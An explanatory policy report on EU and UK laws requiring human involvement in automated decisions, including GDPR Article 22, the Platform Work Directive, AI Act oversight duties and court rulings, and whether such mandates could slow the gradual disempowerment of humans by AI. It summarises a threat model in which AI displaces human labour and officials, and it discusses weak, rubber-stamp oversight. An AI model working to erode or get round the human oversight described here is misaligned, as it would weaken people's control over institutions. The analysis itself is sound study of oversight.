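# Laws that require a human in automated decisions, and whether they could limit gradual disempowerment

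## What human-involvement mandates are and what they are asked to prevent

A human-involvement mandate is a legal rule that requires a person to take, approve, oversee or review a decision that a machine makes or shapes. The two best-known examples are European. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions about people that software makes alone. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to build certain AI systems so that people can monitor, override and stop them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, puts the number of such government policies at more than forty, based on a survey by the researcher Ben Green.

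Lawmakers wrote most of these rules to protect the person affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant or a job candidate. Some AI risk researchers now worry that humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work people do there, and they list required human oversight among the things that might slow this loss. A rule that protects loan applicants well may do nothing to slow it.

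### One blocked account, four kinds of rule

A ride-hailing company's software might flag a driver for taking needless detours to inflate fares and block the driver's account without anyone at the company looking at the case. The driver then can't earn money through the app until the block ends.

The example resembles a real case. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers in Europe on this ground between 2018 and 2022, according to Toby Sterling's Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (August 2026). The Dutch data protection authority (the national regulator that enforces the GDPR) fined Uber nearly €825 million, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from its French counterpart, CNIL. Uber says it will appeal. The law could deal with such a block in four ways.

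A ban on solely automated decisions forbids the software to block the driver's account by itself. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, and the Dutch regulator took the view that losing access to fares qualifies. So the company must have a person decide whether to block an account the software flags. That person's involvement is meaningful only if they have the authority, competence, information and time to decide otherwise. According to GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, the ban does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak justification in the driver's case.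 The text of the 2024 Platform Work Directive on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, states that nobody can assume people who work through apps consent freely, because many cannot refuse without harming their position.

A right to human review afterwards lets the software act first. It blocks a driver's account, the driver complains, and only then does a person look at the case. The GDPR relies on this right where an exception to its ban applies: the driver can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. Under the Platform Work Directive, the company must give the driver written reasons by the day the block takes effect, and a reasoned reply within two weeks of a request for review. The driver may go without fares while waiting. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto question whether such late review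 can undo the harm under EU content moderation rules, which let software take down a post and require qualified staff only for handling the complaint.

A duty to build in and staff oversight applies to the system as a whole, so nobody has to review an individual decision, such as a ride-hailing company's fraud detector blocking a driver. The AI Act imposes this duty on high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring and managing workers, and divides it between two parties. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that a person can disregard or reverse its output, or halt it with a stop button or similar control, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The deployer, here the ride-hailing company, must assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This helps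 drivers if those people notice a pattern of errors, such as the fraud detector misfiring whenever a bridge closes, but they may never notice an isolated case of a driver being wrongly blocked.

Under a reserved-task rule, only a human may do a given task or fill a given post. For example, Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive says that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the driver's account "shall be taken by a human being". The article has no exception for consent or for the needs of the contract. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). This is the strictest of the four rules on paper, but the software may still pick out the suspects and recommend the block. The article also sets no minimum time for reviewing each file, so an employee who quickly approves a long list of blocks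 could still satisfy its wording.

### Augmentation and replacement

All four rules let a company keep using the software, but restrict, to different degrees, how much of the deciding it can take away from its staff. Suppose the company employs a fraud investigator. The same technology can augment the investigator's work, by finding suspicious trips and leaving the investigator to decide what to do about them, or replace the investigator, by both finding the trips and blocking the accounts.

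As long as the investigator catches mistakes the software makes, the company has its own reason to keep both. The case for a law begins when the investigator stops catching mistakes, or when the software becomes so cheap that its mistakes no longer matter to the company. A company that keeps its investigators then has higher costs than a rival that replaces them. A law that binds both companies removes the rival's advantage, at least within one jurisdiction. This is enforced augmentation, the use of law to keep AI as an aid to human decision-makers whom companies would otherwise replace.

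The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whose work Crootof and colleagues discuss, would make it a founding principle of robotics that machines complement professionals and do not replace them. He argues partly that people catch machines' mistakes. He also argues that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves, and that money spent on human decision-makers returns to the economy when they spend it. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has an interest in protecting their jobs, expresses a milder version of the same preference with the term "augmented intelligence".

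Crootof and colleagues are troubled by the use of these mandates to protect jobs. They argue that keeping doctors in the process may be fine, but not if the protected doctors injure more patients, and that keeping truckers at the wheel could mean more accidents and more expensive freight. They also object that professions that want to keep their jobs tend to present this as a concern about errors. A legislature that accepts this framing overlooks an obvious alternative, demanding better software.

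### What the required person is for

Policymakers who put a human into an automated process rarely say what they want the human to do. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles, and one person may fill several at once. The right-hand column applies each role to the blocked driver.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the driver's case |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the result to the circumstances, counter bias | Notice that roadworks explain the detour |
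| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Halt the software when it starts blocking everyone |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explain why the trips looked fraudulent |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Hear the driver out |
| Accountability | Carry liability or blame | Answer for a wrongful block |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has acted on worries about automation | Appear in the company's policy document |
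| Friction | Slow the process down | Limit how many accounts the company can block in a day |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | Stay on the payroll |
| Interface | Connect people with the system | Take the driver's call and type in the details |

The most familiar of these purposes is catching errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system called MIDAS that, without human involvement, accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer. A later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. When a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent of the fraud allegations were wrong. The reviewers seem to have helped a great deal, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and human review still left almost half of the accusations wrong.

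Dignity and the chance to be heard are harder to measure. Lee Bygrave, a scholar of data protection law, interprets the European restriction on automated decisions as a guard against treating people as objects and reducing them to a "data shadow". On a strong version of this view, the mere presence of a human shows respect. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more palatable, in which the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to the driver's explanation or giving reasons that the driver can contest. They also cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI took part in them, though where the data came from had a far larger effect than who or what decided.

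Accountability is the purpose most open to abuse. A person with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision can fairly be held responsible for it. Many people in these processes have none of these and are blamed anyway. Crootof and colleagues describe the collision of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The crew then lost track of which station was steering, partly because the display showed it in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) criticises British and EU law on related grounds. It argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the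 human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility without "scapegoating" whoever happened to be there.

The powers a person needs depend on the legislature's purpose in requiring one. A person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to explain a decision must understand how the machine reached it but needs no power over it, and one who is there as a scapegoat only has to be present.

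Crootof and colleagues describe their list as illustrative, and it does not include keeping power in human hands. The friction and warm-body roles come closest, since requiring a human can slow the spread of automation and preserve a job. But people can hold a job without having any say in what their employer does. The argument that mandates should also keep power in human hands comes from research on AI risk.

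### The gradual disempowerment argument

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden loss of control, in which a powerful system outwits its makers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route that does not require an AI to rebel. The paper starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures currently give people a fair amount of what they want, but that nothing guarantees this.

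People steer these institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that the institutions cannot run without people. In their example, someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas all work for pay, and the buyer has money mainly because the buyer's own work is useful to somebody. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. An economy like that serves people because people both do the work and buy what it produces.

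States have similarly depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks. On this account, governments built schools and extended political rights in large part because they needed skilled workers and willing troops. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live off oil or similar income rather than taxes, as evidence of what happens when this need weakens. Such governments have less need to listen to their citizens, and they can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army.

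AI could remove the need for human participation altogether. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but a person has to know which sum to do. If a machine can do both, people have less work to move on to. If that happens across most kinds of work, wages would stop being the main way people get money, governments would collect their revenue from AI profits, and software would replace police officers who might have refused an order. Where an institution already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may also produce those results more effectively than human staff did.

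People also cannot count on one institution to protect them from another. Companies can spend their profits from automation on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the state redistributes the wealth that AI creates, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues define the end point as a population that cannot command resources or influence outcomes and, in the worst case, cannot secure its own subsistence.

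This can happen even if hardly anyone wants it. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a competitor that hands its decisions to AI, so a manager who would rather keep the staff may have to choose between replacing them and losing the business. AI systems can work around the clock, and a company can copy them for the price of computing power. Employers also have to pay taxes and follow safety rules when they employ people, with few equivalents for machines. The expectation of automation adds to the pressure, because firms and workers stop investing in skills they think will soon be worthless, which makes replacing workers more attractive.

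States face the same pressure from each other, since a government that relies on people for defence or administration risks falling behind one that does not. Rulers have a further reason to prefer AI officials, which, if the controls on them hold, take no bribes, build no power base of their own and never object on grounds of conscience. On this argument, the absence of conscientious objection helps the ruler at everyone else's expense. The harm comes from the combined effect of decisions that each make sense to whoever takes them.

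The argument rests on reasoning about incentives rather than observed cases, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen institutions that can do without people. Rentier states are suggestive, but they still need human officials and soldiers. The argument also depends heavily on AI improving until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption these scenarios share.

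People may not be able to keep deliberate control, such as voting, once institutions no longer depend on their work. Retired people are a possible counterexample, because they do little paid work and politicians still court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections can continue while mattering less and less, as politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law is. The counterexample is also weaker than it looks, because retired people vote in a system that working people still sustain. On balance, the argument that deliberate control would weaken too is plausible but unproven.

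### An old tool and a new demand

Most human-involvement mandates were written to catch errors, protect dignity and ensure accountability, and keeping power in human hands is a new purpose for them. The Platform Work Directive's stated aims are to improve working conditions and protect personal data, and its preamble on EUR-Lex justifies human decisions on account blocks by the serious impact these have on workers. In the 2021 draft of the AI Act, the aim of human oversight was to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which Crootof and colleagues read as a mixture of error correction and dignity. The GDPR's ban grew out of the worry about objectification that Bygrave describes.

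The blocked driver needs a reviewer who gets the case right, or at least listens. Preventing disempowerment requires a reviewer whom the company cannot do without and who is able to refuse, as a police officer can. If the reviewer approves whatever the software proposes, the public gains no power over the company, however accurate the software is. A reviewer who often disagrees with the software may preserve some human influence even while making the decisions slightly worse, but a law meant to reduce errors gives nobody a reason to accept worse decisions. If the software keeps improving, the law's own purpose will eventually become a reason to remove the human.

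## The GDPR rule on solely automated decisions

The restriction in Article 22 of the GDPR began in France in 1978, almost forty years before the GDPR. The officials who brought it into European law gave several reasons for it, and one is close to the worry about humans losing influence. The final text does much less than that reason would suggest.

### From a French law of 1978 to the GDPR

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government project called SAFARI, which would have used a single identity number to link the files that different authorities held on each citizen. The scandal led to a commission of inquiry and, in January 1978, to a data protection law. Its first article states that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberty. Its second article barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour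 on an automated profile of them. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision, and European law has kept this weaker standard ever since.

The European Commission took up the idea in 1990, when it proposed what became the 1995 Data Protection Directive. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission argued that when powerful institutions make decisions about a person based only on their "data shadow", the person loses the "capacity to influence decision-making processes within those institutions". In 1992 it also argued that because a computer's output looks objective, an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

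The drafters' 1990 reason comes closest to the argument about gradual disempowerment. But they wanted to protect the influence of the person affected by the decision, who can argue with an official but not with a score. They weren't trying to preserve the official's power to refuse. The 1992 reason fits their rule rather badly, because an official who always trusts the computer still formally counts as a human decision-maker.

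Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, if the processing was meant to evaluate things like their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. Each country had to write this into its own law, and the laws differed. Belgium banned such decisions, while the United Kingdom let people notify a company in writing that they did not want one.

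The GDPR, which has applied directly across the EU since May 2018, extended the rule to any solely automated decision with serious effects, whether or not the software evaluates someone's personality or conduct. It tightened the exception for contracts, added one for explicit consent, and made human intervention a minimum safeguard. It also allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The reasons for the rule also shifted. The GDPR's preamble asks companies to use sound statistical methods, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination, all of which better software could in principle do without a human.

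### What each clause requires

According to the GDPR's preamble, Article 22 covers decisions such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruitment that involves no human. For the details, companies and courts have mostly relied on guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted jointly and revised in February 2018.

Article 22 applies only if a decision has "legal effects" or affects the person in a similarly significant way. A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract, denying a social benefit or refusing entry to a country. Refusing a loan has no legal effects, since nobody has a right to a loan, but it can be similarly significant. The regulators look at how much a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads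 to exclusion or discrimination. Most targeted advertising falls below this threshold, but repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone already in financial trouble might meet it.

The contract exception applies when an automated decision is "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract. In 2018 the regulators interpreted this narrowly, saying that automation is not necessary if the company could use an effective and less intrusive method. But they accepted that a high volume of cases can make automation necessary. For example, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may have no practical way to find suitable candidates without first using software to remove the irrelevant ones.

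A national or EU law can also authorise automated decisions, for instance to detect fraud or tax evasion. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 itself does not require them to include human review. The remaining exception is explicit consent. Under any of the exceptions, a company needs a further justification to base the decision on sensitive data such as health, religion or ethnic origin.

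A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. According to the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the result, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person supplies. This standard is demanding, but a bank need not review a refusal that nobody contests, so the number of reviewers it needs depends on how many customers complain.

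### A ban or a right to object

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, and lawyers argued for years over whether this is a ban or a right that people have to invoke. If people have to invoke it, a bank can automate all its refusals and exempt the few customers who object. Under a ban, the bank needs one of the three exceptions before it automates any refusals.

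The text favours reading Article 22 as a right that people must invoke rather than as a ban. It is in the chapter on individual rights, next to the rights to see and erase one's data, which people exercise by asking. The EU's parallel 2016 law on police data explicitly requires member states to prohibit such decisions, so the legislators could have written Article 22 as a ban if they had wanted one.

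The exceptions, however, suggest that Article 22 applies even if nobody objects. If a bank could automate decisions freely until somebody objected, it would have no reason to obtain explicit consent beforehand. The regulators therefore treated the article as a general ban in their 2018 guidelines. The EU Court of Justice agreed in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that the article is a prohibition in principle, whether or not anyone invokes it.

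Whether the rule is a right or a ban matters a good deal for the argument about disempowerment. A right that people must invoke barely changes competition between companies, because few customers know that software decided their case and even fewer complain. A ban applies to every lender in the EU from the start, as enforced augmentation requires, but it works only as long as the exceptions stay narrow and loan officers actually help decide.

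### The reviewer who changes nothing

The word "solely" gives companies a simple way to avoid the rule. If a bank clerk clicks "confirm" on each refusal, then on a literal reading the decision no longer rests on software alone, and neither the ban nor the right to human intervention applies. Customers would have fewer rights if an inattentive clerk confirmed their refusal than if the software refused them without a clerk.

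In 2018, the regulators wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person who provides it must consider all the relevant data. This passage is the source of the usual test of meaningful involvement, which also requires that person to have authority and competence.

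Under this test, many cases fall between a clerk who only clicks and an officer who really decides. In a 2019 article titled *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, used the term "quasi-automation" for some of these, in which the system is effectively automated and people only rubber-stamp its results. His cases were self-driving cars, police searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation at Facebook. To tell such systems from real human decisions, he proposed looking at practical conditions, such as how long people have for each case, how qualified they are, what information they can see and whether they can change the outcome.

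Wagner and others made a similar point in an earlier study. People who approve a decision prepared by an algorithm often lack the time, context or skills to judge the case. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) takes up this point in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, and adds that people may also follow the computer's advice to limit their own responsibility. He concludes that many of the risks of discrimination are much the same whether a decision is fully or only partly automated, which makes it odd for the GDPR rule to cover only "solely" automated decisions.

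This distinction is also hard to check from outside. A customer who is refused cannot see whether the clerk spent ten minutes or two seconds on the file, and has to rely on a regulator or a court to find out.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA gives German banks and shops a score for each consumer that estimates how likely that person is to repay a debt. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

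The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Wiesbaden judges pointed out that if SCHUFA was right, there was a gap in the law. Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA because it made no decision, and the bank that did make the decision could not explain a score it had not calculated.

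The Court of Justice closed this gap by interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. If a lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, then producing the score is itself a solely automated decision, and the agency that produces it needs an exception. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case, so the lender's use of SCHUFA's scores met this condition.

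The judgment (C-634/21) narrows the gap that Wagner described, because the rule's application depends on how much weight the score carries in practice. SCHUFA could not avoid the rule by arguing that a person at the bank made the decision. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a ride-hailing company that buys a fraud score from a supplier and blocks nearly every driver the score flags as suspicious.

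The court set no threshold for how much reliance on a score is too much, and reliance in "almost every case" is easy to classify. A lender that departs from the score in one case out of ten, or combines it with two other automated checks, could argue that it does not draw strongly on the score. The judgment also does not require anyone to hire a loan officer. An agency whose scores fall under Article 22 can look for an exception instead, and Germany already had a statute on credit scoring that might have served as one. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that this statute was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that question to them.

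### Dun and Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

People can contest a decision only if they know roughly why it went against them. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a company that takes solely automated decisions must give the people affected "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in a February 2025 case involving the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22).

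An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She spent years trying to learn how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result. The Austrian authorities ordered it to tell her but did not enforce the order.

The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a concise, easily understood form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that a company might show how far different personal data would have changed the result. An applicant could learn, for example, that the agency would have approved her if she had lived at her address for two more years.

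Agencies often reply that such details are trade secrets. The court ruled that a company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. A country cannot have a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access, as Austria did.

The judgment makes the right to contest a decision more useful, because a customer who knows which facts counted against her can show that one is wrong. It also weakens one argument for requiring a human. Crootof and colleagues include giving reasons among the roles a person in the process can fill, but a company could meet the court's standard with an automatically generated explanation. As these explanations improve, companies have less need for employees who understand their decisions.

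### The Commission's proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Commission said the package would simplify the rules and make European companies more competitive without lowering protection.

The proposal replaces the phrase about a right with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. It also widens the exception for contracts, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

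AK Europa is the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. Its position paper *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) objects that the Commission is moving away from a general ban. *Beyond Simplification*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, makes the same objection in more detail, describing the change as a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. It also warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

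The change to the contract exception is far more serious than the change the complaint about permission addresses. At present, a bank's claim that it needs to automate a loan decision is weaker if a loan officer could make that decision. Under the proposal, whether a loan officer could do so would no longer matter. The complaint about permission is weaker because a rule that allows something "only where" certain conditions hold still forbids it everywhere else. The new wording would also arguably have ended the old dispute about whether people must invoke the article.

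The Commission has an argument for the change, since a human could in principle decide almost any loan or job application, and a strict reading of "necessary" would therefore leave the exception nearly empty. Companies also cannot easily tell how strictly a regulator will read the word. But the proposal resolves this uncertainty entirely in favour of automation. Under its preamble, a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one, so it would compare software only with other software, not with a person. Because employment, credit and insurance all rely on contracts, Article 22 would no longer give companies in those fields much reason to involve a human before a decision takes effect.

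### The Council's and Parliament's positions

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must both agree before the proposal becomes law. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the Council's first compromise text, in early 2026, deleted the amendment to Article 22.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, restores a version of the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision and keeps the minimum safeguards, which let a person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. But its preamble appears to retain the Commission's wider contract exception, since it still provides that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take. The same passage appears in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*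 (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June. The governments seem to have accepted the objection to the wording but rejected the objection to the contract exception, which has larger practical consequences.

The member states' ambassadors agreed on the final mandate, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October 2026. It probably keeps the June approach to Article 22. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), the late bargaining was about trade secrets and burdens on small companies. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) describes the mandate's main changes to the GDPR, such as those on biometric data and AI training, but doesn't mention automated decisions.

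Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. A joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees, published in June, largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The full Parliament may not follow that draft. Rijo reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and that the privacy group noyb rated 248 of the amendments from the centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group, as weakening privacy. The campaign group Liberties said in June that it was surprised the Council was defending the core of the GDPR while Parliament seemed readier to cut it.

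In March the EU's heads of government asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026. Until the two institutions agree, the 2016 text of Article 22 and the court's reading of it continue to apply.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and has since gone further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026.

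The new law removes the general ban. A British bank can let software refuse loans without showing that this is necessary for a contract, that a law authorises it or that the customer has consented. The bank still needs a lawful ground for using the data, but its own legitimate interests can now be enough. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

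| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards, unless the decision uses sensitive data |
| Where the law defines human involvement | Regulators' guidelines and court rulings | The statute itself, which ministers can supplement |
| What the affected person can demand | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | The same, plus information about the decision, for all significant automated decisions |

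The British text is stricter in one respect. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts the regulators' 2018 test into statute. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, so the role of a clerk who merely passes on a score would be less likely to qualify. But Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. A future government could use this power to require more time and authority for reviewers, or to declare that a quick check is enough.

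Human review, which Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights discussed in a September 2026 report, is now the main safeguard in the British system, because little else stops a company from fully automating its decisions. But it helps only the people who ask for it. A refused loan applicant who does not know about the right to a review is in much the same position as the people in Michigan who never saw MIDAS's questionnaires. A British lender therefore needs only enough staff to answer complaints, and can let software decide everything else.

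## The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how a company reached a particular decision. The AI Act's oversight duty starts earlier, while a software company is still designing its product, and applies even if nobody complains. It covers only high-risk AI systems, and companies do not have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Which systems are high-risk

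According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system can be high-risk for two reasons. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law requires an outside body to assess before sale, as with many medical devices. The second is that its intended purpose is one of the specific uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

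Suppose a software firm sells a program that reads job applications, gives each candidate a score out of 100 and recommends whom to interview. An employer uses it to fill a vacancy with 500 applicants. The firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Recruitment is on the list, so the program is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

The employer can't change the system's classification by having a recruiter make the final choice. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect" on the classification because it does not change the system's purpose. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, the rule does not apply if a person really makes the decision. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was still consulting on them in July 2026.

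Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission interprets narrowly. The examples below come from its draft.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking documents or labelling them "less useful" |
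| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Showing officials where their finished benefit decisions depart from earlier ones | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

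The CV-screening program meets none of these conditions. It scores candidates, which is more than a procedural task, and it recommends whom to interview, which is more than preparation. Even if it met one, it would still be high-risk, because the exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's reliability or performance at work, which is most of what a program that scores job candidates does. The firm also can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the program into modules that each seem low-risk, since the Commission would assess the combination as one system, as it would a group of AI agents that work together.

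The exemption gives software firms a reason to leave the assessment of applicants to people, because a tool that only files and searches applications avoids the cost of compliance. To that extent, the exemption works like enforced augmentation. But software that scores applicants remains legal, and an employer that wants to save its recruiters' time can buy a compliant version.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to national authorities on request. An employer may also become a provider without meaning to. The legal blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates its own AI agent to sift CVs. That organisation would have to meet the design duties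 as well as a user's duties.

### What the provider must build in

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, an employer might misuse a program designed for office jobs by using it to rank nurses.

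The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. The software firm might add a screen that shows why a candidate scored badly, and instruct employers to have a recruiter check a sample of rejections.

Under Article 14(4), the system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things:

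- Understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for malfunctions. A recruiter might need to know that the program handles career breaks badly, and be able to see that it has rejected every applicant from one university since Monday.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.
- Interpret the output correctly. A recruiter who sees a score of 80 has to know whether it is a prediction of success in the job or only a measure of how closely the CV matches the advertisement.
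- Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, for example by interviewing the candidate whom the program ranked 400th.
- Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The provider must do all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves it considerable discretion. The clause on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, since a recruiter can be aware of the bias and still follow a wrong score. More importantly, Article 14(4) only lists abilities. It requires that the recruiter be able to override the program, but it doesn't require the recruiter to open any given application.

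### The two-person check

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches the faces of passers-by against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These are the only systems for which Article 14 requires human approval before any action based on the output.

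The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can have some of the most serious consequences, such as an arrest or a refusal of entry. A national legislature could therefore exempt its police, while a stadium operator would still need two people to check a match, if the law allowed it to use such a system at all.

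### What the employer must do

The software firm can't control who oversees its program, so Article 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes the employer responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. An intern who isn't allowed to contradict the head of recruitment would lack the required authority.

A senior recruiter who has ten seconds for each application is a harder case. Article 26 does not mention time, so anyone who objects to the workload would have to argue that the recruiter lacks "support". The article also lets deployers organise their own resources and sets no minimum number of overseers, so one well-trained recruiter might satisfy it whether there are 500 applications or 50,000.

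Under the same article, the employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the program, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the program presents a risk. It must inform its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, and it must tell candidates that such a system is helping to make decisions about them.

A rejected candidate can then request an explanation under Article 86. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision if the decision was based on the output of a listed system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

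Unlike the GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case, Article 86 also covers a candidate whom a recruiter rejected after seeing a low score. But it entitles the candidate only to an explanation, and the employer does not have to reconsider the application.

### A gate or a switch

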